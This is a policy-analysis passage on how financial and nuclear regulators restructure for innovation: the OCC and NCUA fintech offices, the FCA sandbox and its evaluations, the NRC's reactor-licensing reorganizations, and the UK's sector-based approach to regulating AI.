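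The OCC's larger changes took place outside the office. OBA's *OCC to divide supervisory functions by bank size* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency split bank supervision into three units for large, midsize and community banks. Earlier that year, its previous leaders had merged two supervision departments. In June 2026 the OCC (2026) named a senior deputy comptroller to run its technology, including its policies on AI and data. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said the appointment would also help the agency evaluate the technology that banks use. In OCC's *Jonathan V. Gould Marks One Year as Comptroller of the Currency* (2026), Gould promised to use AI to reach supervisory conclusions faster. The OCC has therefore put a more senior official in charge of its own technology than it chose to lead the fintech office when it opened, who was a deputy comptroller.

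The NCUA lost far more people. Its draft budget, published in September 2025, cut its positions from 1,255 to 967 (NCUA, 2025). According to Reg Report's *Some 250 employees expected to leave NCUA this year* (2025), the agency expected voluntary departures to remove 30.7 percent of its central office staff and 20.3 percent of its regional staff, which includes most examiners. A fintech office under the executive director is part of the central office, so it was more exposed to departures than a specialist on a regional examination team.

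The NCUA still treats innovation as important, and its *Strategic Plan* (2026) makes access to financial services and responsible innovation one of three priorities. In *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*, its chairman, Hauptman (2025), told Congress about a new web page that helps credit unions manage the risks of AI. A web page can reach all 4,300 or so credit unions cheaply, but it does not give examiners anyone to consult about a difficult model.

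By June 2025, the NCUA had written a workforce plan for its fintech office but was still working out what fintech staff and skills it needed. In January 2026, the NCUA (2026) published a leadership list that names the heads of about ten central offices but not the head of the fintech office. The office has not necessarily closed, since the post could be vacant or the office could have moved under another. In April, the NCUA (2026) told its board that it expects to finish its reorganization by December 31, 2027.

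## The UK Financial Conduct Authority's innovation hub and sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses financial firms in the United Kingdom and supervises how they treat customers. A British start-up in payments, investment advice or insurance sales usually needs permission only from the FCA, while an American one may have to deal with several federal agencies and state regulators. Parliament also requires the FCA to promote competition in the interests of consumers, so helping new firms into the market is part of its job.

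The FCA opened Project Innovate in October 2014 as a small team that explained the rules to firms with unusual business models. In 2016 it added the sandbox and an Advice Unit for automated financial advice. The project became a permanent department in 2017, and in late 2018 the agency merged its innovation teams into one division, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). Advice is still the larger part of the work. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* review reports that by the end of 2023 the advice service, now called Innovation Pathways, had accepted 735 of 2,000 applications, and the sandbox had accepted 172 of 629.

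### Who gets in, and what they get

Applicants to the sandbox must meet five criteria. The product must serve the UK financial market, be genuinely new and offer a likely benefit to consumers, and the firm must need the FCA's help and be ready to test. The FCA's application guide lists what counts for and against each criterion. An application is weaker, for example, if the firm already has a supervisor who could answer its question, or if the product looks like a way around the rules. The sandbox team assesses applications with help from experts elsewhere in the agency. The FCA used to admit firms in cohorts, but since 2021 it has taken applications all year. King's *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox* links this change to a government-commissioned review of British fintech.

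The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page describes the tools on offer:

| Tool | What the firm gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorization | A license to run the test | Covers only what the firm and the FCA have agreed |
| Informal steer | An early view of how the rules may apply | The firm relies on it at its own risk, and the FCA can change its mind |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's reading of its rules for this test | Slower than a steer, and the firm needs a more settled business model |
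| Waiver or modification | Relief from an FCA rule that is too burdensome for the test | Cannot touch national or international law |
| No enforcement action letter | A promise not to discipline the firm over the test | Ends with the test and leaves the firm liable to its customers |

In the sandbox's first year, the FCA most often used restricted authorization, an ordinary license with limits attached, despite sandboxes' reputation for suspending the rules. The firm must still meet the Threshold Conditions, the legal minimum for every authorized firm, though staff assess compliance in proportion to the size of the test.

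Innovation staff therefore control which firms enter the sandbox and how the tests run, but a firm needs formal authorization to trade. The FCA links the two processes through a specialized authorization route for firms that its innovation staff have helped, and it can arrange dedicated supervisory support for these firms' first year in business. FinHub and the American banking offices could pass a firm's question to another division, but they offered nothing comparable.

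### A bicycle insurer in the sandbox

Laka wanted to sell bicycle insurance without charging a premium in advance. At the end of each month, its customers would share the cost of that month's claims.

A firm like Laka first fills in an online form, explaining how the product works, what customers could lose and how it would wind down the test if it had to stop early. The sandbox team replies within two to three weeks. If the firm meets the criteria, a case officer helps it turn its proposal into a testing plan, and the FCA admits the firm once both agree on the plan.

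Laka first needed to know which of its activities the law regulated. The FCA gave it an informal steer, which allowed it to apply for the right restricted authorization. The case officer and the company also had to deal with a risk to customers, since a month with many claims could produce an unexpectedly high bill. Laka capped the bills, so customers always knew the most they could owe.

Tests usually last about six months. The sandbox team monitors them, and the firm submits a final report before it leaves. Laka later received authorization without restrictions and now sells its insurance on a larger scale. FF News reports that research by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance found the exit stage the least clear, and that some firms had no definite "graduation day".

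Many firms that apply to the sandbox never run a test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the sandbox accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to its first two cohorts, and nine of those 50 never tested, some because they could not secure a partner. Banks refused accounts to several participants, especially those using shared ledgers. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves or run a trading venue generally could not meet the capital requirements even for a small test. By the sandbox's tenth year, only 44 percent of the wholesale finance firms it had accepted had tested.

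### Sandbox entry and capital raised

The best-known evidence on the sandbox comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), which examines whether entry helped firms raise capital. Three of the four economists worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They looked up the 118 firms that the FCA had accepted in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019 in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals. After removing large companies and firms with missing data, they had quarterly funding records for 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019.

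Comparing each firm's funding before and after entry would not have been enough, because young firms often raise more as they grow and investors' enthusiasm for fintech was changing from year to year. The economists needed an estimate of what the sandbox firms would have raised anyway, so they built two comparison groups:

- **Later entrants.** Firms in the later cohorts had not yet entered when the earlier ones did. They eventually passed the same selection, which makes them a better comparison than fintech firms in general.
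- **Matched outsiders.** From a random sample of about 1,400 fintech firms, the economists picked those that resembled a sandbox firm in age, industry, location, business status and the gender of the chief executive. This gave them 158 outsiders for 54 sandbox firms.

They then estimated a difference-in-differences model, which in its basic form is:

$$y_{f,t} = \beta \cdot \text{Post}_{f,t} + \theta_f + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{f,t}$$

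*y* is the funding that firm *f* raised in quarter *t*, and Post equals 1 once the firm has entered the sandbox and 0 before. θ accounts for everything about a firm that stays the same over time, such as a talented founder. τ accounts for whatever affected all firms in that quarter, and ε is what remains unexplained. β is the change in funding that goes with entry.

Both comparisons gave an increase of about 15 percent, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 percent. The FCA's headline statistics include the resulting claim that sandbox firms are 50 percent more likely to raise funding. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years.

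The 15 percent is a rough estimate. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends partly on whether the money is counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. Other statistical methods also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

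Selection is the larger problem because, as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge, the FCA does not choose firms at random. They found that firms in different cohorts looked broadly alike and that future entrants were not raising more money before they entered. These checks make it unlikely that the FCA simply picked firms whose funding was already rising.

The study's methods do much less to rule out a coincidence of timing. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and according to its guide, it considers whether they have enough money for authorization and the test. A start-up that has just finished building its product is also likely to approach investors then, with or without the sandbox. The model removes fixed differences between firms, but readiness changes over time, and the matching did not measure it well. Rejected applicants would have made a better comparison because they too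 believed they were ready, but the study did not include them.

Some of the detailed results are hard to explain by timing alone. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from the sandbox, as one would expect if the case officers' advice was valuable. Small and young firms gained more, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who know least about a firm and so learn most from the FCA's decision to admit it. This effect on investors may not increase total investment, however, because those who treat admission as a seal of approval may move some of their money away from firms that the FCA turned down.

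In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, the journal version, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) also found that sandbox firms survived at higher rates and had more patents.

### A second study of the same firms

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They matched each sandbox firm with one fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year, then asked separately whether sandbox firms were better than their matches and whether they improved after entry.

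Sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11 at the comparison firms, and raised money in 17.4 percent of quarters, compared with 12.8 percent. None of the estimated changes in size or funding after they entered the sandbox was statistically significant, which suggests that the FCA is good at picking promising firms but does not make them grow faster.

This study is small, with only 38 sandbox firms in its funding sample. It estimates that the chance of raising money after entry fell by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error is about seven points either way, so it cannot exclude the 3.1-point gain that Cornelli and colleagues found. It controls for a firm's industry, while their model controls for the individual firm and is better suited to detecting changes within a firm. A modest and temporary boost to fundraising seems more likely than none, but the headline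 figures probably overstate it.

Hellmann and colleagues also found signs of a wider benefit. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and after a year, other firms in that industry were more likely to raise money. Competitors may have learned from the sandbox what the FCA would accept. Alternatively, firms may apply to the sandbox from industries that are about to boom. The effect also showed up in only a few of the quarters tested.

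### The FCA's own evaluations

The FCA's 2017 report measured a cohort's success by what its firms did next. Three quarters of the first cohort completed their tests, about 90 percent of those were moving toward a wider launch, and at least 40 percent had received investment. These results are encouraging, but the report gives no figures to compare them with.

In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA found that insurance brokers and payments firms coming through the sandbox got a decision on authorization in about 60 percent of the usual time. It acknowledged that this excluded the weeks of help firms received before applying. The FCA also compared the 24 firms in the first cohort with the applicants it had rejected. About two years later, 76 percent of the accepted firms were still active, against 57 percent of the rejected ones. That gap amounts to only about five companies, and the FCA had chosen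 the applicants it thought more promising. The agency conceded that it could not know how its firms would have done without help, and planned to collect better data on those it turned away.

### Copies abroad, and offices without a sandbox

The ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* page counts 199 regulatory sandboxes in 92 countries. *Funding for fintechs* (2021), a BIS review, found that investment in a country's fintech firms rises after it introduces a sandbox. But governments have most reason to open a sandbox when their fintech industry is already growing, so the sandbox may not be the cause of the rise.

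Innovation hubs, the cheaper model, spread in Europe before sandboxes did. In a joint 2018 report, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities found hubs in 21 member states and working sandboxes in only five. They also noted that a national sandbox could not waive requirements set by EU law.

A 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance helps explain the appeal of hubs. Its main finding, quoted in Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), was that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bringing underserved people into the financial system. Regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, and innovation offices could often achieve similar results for less money. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the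 resources a sandbox would take. Bains and Wu (2023), in a note for the International Monetary Fund, similarly advise regulators to strengthen ordinary supervision before adding special teams.

The FCA's own figures support the case for advice. By 2019, 60 firms had won authorization after help from Direct Support, the original Project Innovate service. Cuvva, which sells car insurance by the hour, was fully authorized 11 weeks after asking for help. Another FCA hub, for asset managers, cut decision times from 199 days to 102. Of the first 50 firms that Direct Support helped, 13 later raised a total of more than £165 million, while the 15 start-ups in the first sandbox cohort raised more than £135 million. These comparisons have the same weakness as the sandbox figures, because the FCA chose the firms and gave them a lot of staff time. But if firms do about as well with advice alone, the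 live test probably accounts for only a small part of the sandbox's benefit.

The sandbox model worked badly across borders. In 2019 the FCA helped launch the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which a firm could test in several countries at once. According to Allen, 38 firms applied to its first round in 2020. They had to meet the criteria of every country involved, so only nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test. The network has not run another round.

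### What funding does not measure

Allen's main objection is that the evidence measures only benefits to the firms admitted: capital raised, patents and survival. It does not show whether customers got cheaper or safer products, or whether the regulator became better at its job. Cornelli and colleagues accept the point, and write that their results do not show that sandboxes improve welfare overall.

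Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much from sandboxes as they hope. Firms volunteer for a sandbox, so the regulator does not encounter those that already comply with the law or those that deny it applies to them. Staff who select a firm and coach it through a test may come to want it to succeed and may adopt its view of the industry. Allen cites Douglas Sarro's research on Canadian securities regulators, which used sandbox arrangements to oversee crypto trading platforms long after the platforms had supposedly left the sandbox. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on risks that resembled familiar ones, or after serious harm had drawn public attention.

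The objection fits some sandboxes better than the FCA's. Allen describes looser rules combined with extra guidance, but most British participants got a limited license and more supervision than an ordinary new firm. The FCA made companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies guarantee full refunds if funds went missing. It had qualified advisers check automated advice, and it made a company that promised to sell homes within 90 days hold extra capital in case it failed. Some tests produced direct evidence of benefit. In one by HSBC and the start-up Pariti, customers using automatic savings rules put aside about 20 percent more than similar customers outside the trial.

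But these protections apply during a small test, and most customers arrive after it ends. The FCA reviewed two automated-advice firms that its Advice Unit had helped and found them mostly sound, with some weaknesses in how they disclosed costs. Its 2019 evaluation otherwise has no figures on complaints or rule breaches at the firms the agency supported, though it lists both as things the agency might monitor. Such figures would be far better evidence on Allen's question than another study of funding.

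### London Capital & Finance

Most consumers depend on the FCA's ordinary supervision, which failed badly during the sandbox's first years. London Capital & Finance sold bonds to about 11,600 people and collapsed in January 2019, owing them roughly £237 million. The FCA had authorized the company in June 2016, within weeks of opening the sandbox. The company did not need authorization to issue its own bonds, but it advertised its authorized status to reassure buyers.

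Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, led an independent investigation and concluded in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company in a way that allowed the regulator to meet its statutory objectives. Staff concentrated on the company's regulated activities, a very small part of its business, and did not look at the business as a whole. Those who handled its file lacked the training to recognize signs of fraud in its accounts. Members of the public and a financial adviser had raised concerns, but the FCA did not put the warnings together, and its contact center wrongly reassured some callers. The FCA apologized to the bondholders, accepted all nine of Gloster's recommendations to it, and promised to improve its training and use of information.

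London Capital & Finance was never in the sandbox, so its collapse is not evidence that the scheme harmed anyone, but it does show how little of the FCA's work the scheme covered. Laka's case officer asked what customers might lose before the company sold any policies, while nobody at the FCA took responsibility for assessing London Capital & Finance as a whole, which was taking in hundreds of millions of pounds. The agency could give close attention to 172 sandbox firms over seven years, but it regulates tens of thousands. Gloster also found that staff missed warning signs while processing London Capital & Finance's applications for permission, which is a reason for caution about counting fast authorization as a success.

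### The AI Lab

Firms were bringing AI products to the FCA's innovation staff long before the agency set up a program for such products. By the end of 2023 it had received 370 applications involving AI and accepted 48 percent, compared with 34 percent of applications overall. It announced an AI Lab in 2024 and now specifically invites AI proposals on its sandbox page. Firms that are not ready for real customers can use the Digital Sandbox, an online platform with data sets for building prototypes.

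In 2025 the FCA added two services. The Supercharged Sandbox, which it runs with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and tools for experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use an AI system with customers, and its first participants included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. These banks already have full licenses, so they don't need the restricted license that most sandbox start-ups needed. The FCA and other British regulators are applying existing rules to AI, and the banks mainly want to know how those rules affect a particular system.

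The FCA's staff therefore need to understand AI systems well enough to question a large bank about them, which is harder than guiding a start-up through a license application. The test is also less conclusive than it was for Laka, whose insurance worked the same way afterward. A bank may retrain or replace its model soon after the test, and the FCA's ordinary supervisors would then have to notice the change.

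## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and new reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear reactors in the United States and inspects them for as long as they run. The regulators in the earlier cases mostly reorganized after a technology had arrived, but the NRC reorganized in advance. In 2006 it created an office to handle the many new reactors that power companies had told it to expect, but the companies built very few of them. The NRC merged the office back into its parent office in 2019 and set up a similar one in 2026.

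### The Office of New Reactors

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created tax incentives for nuclear power, and companies began sending the NRC letters of intent to apply for licenses. In August 2006 the NRC (2006) told Congress that it had letters covering 19 applications for up to 27 reactors. Each application would be for a combined license, which allows a company to both build and run a reactor. According to the magazine article *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount*, one review took 100,000 hours or 30 months, plus 12 months for public hearings.

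At the time, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation handled both new applications and the country's 104 licensed reactors. In *Reorganization of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, NRC staff proposed splitting the office. They expected that it would otherwise have to grow from nine technical divisions to 13 by fiscal 2008, making it about four times the size of the next largest office. They also expected that its director would have too much to supervise and that existing plants would compete with new ones for attention.

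The new office took over applications for reactor designs, sites and combined licenses, including the authority to sign them, so it had decision rights that FinHub and the FDA's digital health center lacked. It also directed construction inspections, which a new unit in Atlanta carried out. The old office kept the existing plants and some work that served both offices, such as writing rules and licensing plant operators. A few technical skills could not be divided because only one person on the staff had them.

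The staff also had to reconcile the split with a 1974 law that gives the director of the old office the "principal" licensing functions for reactors. They argued that it was legal because the old office would still handle some 1,500 licensing actions. The commissioners approved the split in July 2006, and the NRC (2006) expected the new office to open by January 2007.

### The wrong forecast

The NRC grew from 3,095 staff in 2005 to 3,976 in 2010, when its budget passed $1 billion for the first time, according to its 2015 internal review, *Achieving Exemplary Nuclear Regulation in the 21st Century*. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Merger* (2016), the Office of New Reactors opened with about 253 staff and had about 469 in 2011, while the office responsible for nearly 100 operating reactors had about 563. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted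 only four or five real new reactors for the new office's staff.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the office had to review applications whether or not anyone later built the reactors. The NRC expected up to 20 applications between 2007 and 2009, and companies had filed 17 by the time of the magazine article. The letters of intent therefore predicted applications fairly well, but not how many companies would go through with their plans. Cheap natural gas reduced interest in new plants, and the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 reduced it further. By 2019 the companies had "mostly withdrawn" their applications, an NRC spokesman said in Exchange Monitor's *NRC Continues Restructuring, Merging Reactor Offices* (2019).

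In January 2007 GAO identified the NRC's ability to gauge its future workload as one of two key uncertainties in its staffing. But the agency would have found it hard to delay hiring, because new staff take a long time to become fully productive and both Congress and the White House wanted to be sure that its reviews would not slow the industry down.

After Fukushima, the NRC used some of its extra capacity by moving people from new-reactor work to safety improvements at existing plants instead of asking Congress for more money. But moving people was slow. The 2015 review found that some offices had vacant funded posts while others had employees in unfunded posts. The agency had no automated system for tracking skills, so supervisors relied on experience and "the grapevine" to find the right person.

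GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) reports that the NRC had cut 587 positions since its 2011 peak but had no goals for the size or skills of its workforce beyond the two-year budget cycle, even though a single license review could take longer than that. The NRC later carried out all three of GAO's recommendations and now forecasts its workload five years ahead. A longer forecast would have helped the agency plan its hiring, but it wouldn't have predicted the fall in gas prices.

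### What the merger did to expertise

The commissioners approved the merger in September 2016 and gave the staff until September 30, 2020 to complete it, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memo from the agency's secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2016). It took effect on October 13, 2019. The NRC (2019) said the merger would balance the staff's workload and make it easier to move critical skills between old and new reactors. In 2006 the agency had separated the same people so that each group could concentrate on one job. Both reasons are sound, because a separate office protects new work from the demands of existing plants but becomes expensive when there is little new work.

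The merged office kept a division for advanced reactors and a team for the reactors still under construction at the Vogtle site in Georgia. The specialists still had their own unit, but it no longer had an office director.

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023), a review of the NRC's readiness for advanced reactors, found that staffing for new-reactor licensing fell by an average of 16 percent a year between fiscal 2016 and 2021, a total drop of more than half. The merger was in effect for only the last two of those years, so it cannot explain most of the decline. The NRC had shrunk the program because applications were disappearing. By fiscal 2023, the division responsible for advanced reactors was 57 people short.

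Some of the lost expertise went to the applicants. Nearly all of the developers GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff to help them through the licensing process. The NRC offered bonuses to recruit and keep specialists but had no way to tell whether the bonuses worked.

### Rules written for water

Every operating power reactor in the United States uses ordinary water to cool its fuel. Many advanced designs use liquid sodium, molten salt or helium instead. The NRC had two licensing procedures, named Part 50 and Part 52 for their places in the federal code, and had generally applied them to water-cooled plants. A requirement about cooling water makes little sense for a reactor that uses another coolant, so the developer has to identify each such rule, ask for an exemption and justify it. One person GAO interviewed said settling these requests before the formal application made the review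 more efficient.

The NRC's review of Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho went badly. In June 2020 the agency accepted the incomplete application for review under a provision for "rare circumstances". It had no consistent standard for accepting such a novel design, and it thought an early start would save time. But the application had such large gaps that the staff could not set a reliable schedule. The NRC denied it in January 2022 and left Oklo free to apply again with more information. It also criticized Oklo's discussions with the staff before applying as limited and ineffective. Oklo told GAO that the denial discouraged private investment in advanced reactors.

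The ill-fitting rules were part of the problem because they made it harder to know what a complete application should contain. But the NRC based its decision on missing information that a safety regulator needs before it can approve a reactor.

Reactors with familiar cooling systems can also be expensive to review. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, report that NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million labor hours on the application for its small water-cooled reactor. NuScale changed the valves in the emergency cooling system during the review, which forced the NRC to repeat work. The agency's structure also made the review harder, because separate technical branches each reviewed their own chapters and struggled to judge safety features that worked together. The NRC now assigns a core team of specialists from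 several disciplines to each advanced reactor application. People GAO interviewed liked the continuity, but some doubted that the agency had enough staff to form teams for many applications at once.

### Part 53

The NRC saw the need for a different kind of rule long before Oklo applied. It began work on technology-neutral regulations in 2003 and asked for public comments on a new Part 53 in May 2006, two months before it approved the Office of New Reactors. It set up the office within months but did not finish the rule. In 2023 it was again drafting a Part 53, which it expected to complete in July 2025. Dave and colleagues describe the rule in 2026 as recently finalized, about 20 years after the first attempt.

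Part 53 concentrates on what a reactor must achieve. A developer analyzes the likelihood and consequences of possible accidents for its design and shows that the risks are acceptable. This should remove the need for many exemptions. It also gives the NRC's staff harder judgments to make, because developers have tested few of these designs and there is little operating experience to check their estimates against. The rule therefore worsens the shortage of specialists. Dave and colleagues add that it leaves the exchange of documents between applicant and regulator unchanged. They are promoting AI agents to replace much of that exchange, but their point is fair.

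### GAO's recommendations

For a review that ran from May 2022 to July 2023, GAO interviewed 17 people and groups, including six developers and three former NRC officials. Many of them did not understand the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts that reviews each application. The NRC and the committee had agreed in 2021 on how to work together but had not published the agreement.

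The NRC has since carried out two of GAO's four recommendations, by issuing guidance on early discussions in 2024 and on the advisory committee in 2025. It is still working on measures of its recruitment and retention. In April 2026 it declined to write procedures for scheduling the review of incomplete applications, because it did not expect to accept any more of them. Instead, it plans to begin parts of a review before it accepts the application. This could spare another company Oklo's experience, but it could also make reviews look shorter if the NRC counts only the time after acceptance.

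### The 2024 act and the 2025 order

Congress and the President then pressed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered the hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants. The NRC has to recover nearly all of its budget from fees and normally charges about $318 an hour, so a 100,000-hour review would cost the applicant about $32 million. The act also required the agency to rewrite its mission statement to emphasize efficiency.

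Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required the NRC to reorganize and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. On February 4, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced its reorganization plan, shortly after the FAA announced its own. According to the NRC's *Changes Ahead*, the agency aimed to have the new structure in place by midsummer.

| Period | New reactors | Existing reactors | Main reason |
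|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | Office of New Reactors | Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation | Keep attention on existing plants during a wave of applications |
| 2019–2026 | Merged Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation | The same office | Move staff as the workload changed |
| From 2026 | Office of Advanced Reactors | Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation for licensing; Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector for oversight | Speed up licensing and make one chain of command accountable |

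Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) notes that the reorganization resembles 2006. The main difference is in inspection. The NRC's four regional offices now report to the chief inspector's office, which should make inspections more consistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update*. The Office of Advanced Reactors licenses and oversees new reactors. Its staff can share what they learn in a review with the inspectors, but the managers who have to meet the licensing deadline also oversee the reactors they approve.

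Reviews had begun to speed up before the new office existed. Dave and colleagues used the NRC's files to estimate that a typical advanced reactor review takes 42 months and costs $89 million, including the applicant's labor. That is as long as the estimate from the 2000s, once the hearings are included. But in December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, instead of the planned 27. The review was for a construction permit, which requires only a preliminary safety analysis, and TerraPower still has to apply for permission to operate. Still, the merged office finished the evaluation ahead of schedule, which suggests that a separate office is not necessary for speed.

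### Independence and staff losses

Critics of the executive order, including former NRC officials, argue that it threatens the independence of an agency Congress set up to judge safety on technical grounds. In June 2025 the President dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chair of the agency. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission probably makes such dismissals easier to defend. The NRC responds that the new structure supports efficient licensing while "continuing to ensure strong oversight" of existing reactors.

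A fixed deadline doesn't necessarily weaken a review, because it can force managers to settle disputes and the NRC can still refuse an application that is not ready, as it did with Oklo's. A deadline is more likely to weaken a review when staff are scarce and their leaders believe they could lose their jobs for refusing an application. Neither the order nor the reorganization has been in place long enough to show its effect on safety.

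Staffing at the NRC gives some reason for concern. FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report* reports that the agency's inspector general found it good at keeping people with critical skills but slow to hire, and that a third of its employees could already retire. Hiring took an average of 148 days in fiscal 2023. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a web page from before the 2026 split, shows that the merged office's director and two of its three deputies were acting officials.

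The NRC is again relying on a forecast. In May 2023 it was reviewing three advanced reactor applications and holding early discussions with 16 other developers. The Department of Energy has promised more than $3 billion to two of the projects, which is a firmer commitment than a letter of intent. Most of the others could disappear if their investors lose interest, as the utilities did after 2009. The NRC would then have to decide whether to merge the Office of Advanced Reactors into another office, as it did with that office's predecessor. The last merger took about three years to complete after the NRC approved it.

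## The United Kingdom's decision to leave AI to existing regulators

The FCA opened its AI Lab under a policy that covers every British regulator. In a March 2023 white paper, the government chose not to create an AI regulator. It set out five principles and asked existing regulators to interpret and apply them in their own fields, as AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes.

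The principles are general. AI systems should be safe, secure, fair, and transparent enough to understand. Someone should be accountable for each system, and people it harms should be able to contest the result. According to MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), which also lists the principles, the government expected regulators to work out how they applied to AI in their field, issue guidance (jointly where a business answered to several regulators), and evaluate their own performance. The principles did not have the force of law, so a regulator could act on them only through its existing powers.

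### Central support

The government promised a central function that would develop the regulators' skills, help them share information and review gaps in their powers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom publishes its strategic approach to AI for 2024/25* (2024). The law firm expected an enlarged AI team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to do this work, which is similar to a program office's.

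The government confirmed the approach in February 2024 in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Electronic Specifier's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen global AI leadership* (2024) reports that it also announced £10 million for regulators' AI skills and tools, such as software that examines AI systems. This was less than a tenth of a package that also paid for AI research. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI. Split equally among 13, the fund would have given each about £770,000, enough for a few specialists for a year or two.

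Ministers also asked key regulators to publish updates by April 30, 2024. According to the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI*, each had to describe the steps it had taken, the AI risks in its sector, and how its capability compared with what it needed. Those that published included the Bank of England and Ofsted, which inspects schools. Progress was uneven, and Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) noted that the energy regulator, Ofgem, was among those just beginning their work.

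### The Alan Turing Institute's warning

The government already had evidence that many regulators were not ready. Its Office for AI had commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with regulators' staff and ongoing feedback from a working group of regulators. It examined regulators' ability to regulate other organizations' use of AI and to use AI in their own work.

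A study by Aitken and colleagues found that the main obstacles for regulators were limited knowledge and skills, too little coordination with one another, and tight resources. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarized the study as finding most regulators badly unprepared. Aitken and colleagues proposed a shared pool of expertise for all regulators, housed in an independent institution.

The study is good evidence of what regulators thought they lacked, but it did not measure their skills, and agencies have an incentive to report shortages to the government that funds them. It came out a few months before ChatGPT, so the need for expertise has probably grown. The central function adopted part of the proposal, but most experts stayed with individual regulators, which differed greatly in how many they could afford.

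### What three regulators built

| Regulator | What it built for AI | What it can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | A small team for AI devices and a sandbox, the AI Airlock | Guidance on devices, their registration, and its response to safety reports | Separate "approved bodies" assess riskier devices before sale |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | A large technical staff and an Online Safety Technology Lab | Codes of practice, investigations and fines | Its online safety powers cover only certain services and harms |
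| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator | AI guidance, a risk toolkit, a sandbox and an advice service | Guidance, investigations and enforcement wherever an organization uses personal data | It cannot veto a new AI product |

Ofcom (2024) had over 100 technology experts in March 2024, about 60 of them in AI. A month later, the MHRA had about three full-time employees working on AI devices and expected to have about 7.5 within the year. The figures are not fully comparable because the MHRA's covers only work on devices and omits staff who build AI tools for the agency itself. But the MHRA was responsible for one of the riskiest uses of AI, and it allowed many AI products in the lowest risk class onto the market without independent assessment. It planned to move many of these products into higher classes.

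Ofcom's specialists work alongside its lawyers and policy staff, so their research can inform its rules. For example, its technologists tested how well common image watermarks resist removal, and Ofcom used its deepfake research in drafting a code on fraudulent advertising. An Ofcom director gave Parliament the same approximate staff numbers in February 2026 as in 2024, so Ofcom has kept its expertise, unlike many American agencies. But its workload has grown. The share of British adults who say they use AI tools rose from 31 to 54 percent in two years, according to Ofcom (2026).

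The ICO's work on AI is mostly advice. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO explains its strategic approach to AI* lists guidance on subjects including automated decisions and how to explain them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, the ICO will also be able to make a company pay for an outside technical report on its system and to compel witnesses to give evidence. The ICO is reorganizing into an Information Commission with a new board, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* (2026). This change will determine who runs the agency's AI work, though it is not specific to AI.

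Ofcom's investigation of the social network X shows the reach and limits of existing powers. Ofcom was the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, after concerns about sexualized images. The Online Safety Act plainly covers X, but the Ofcom director told Parliament that AI chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within the act. Ofcom expects ministers to extend its powers through detailed regulations under newer laws, including the Crime and Policing Act.

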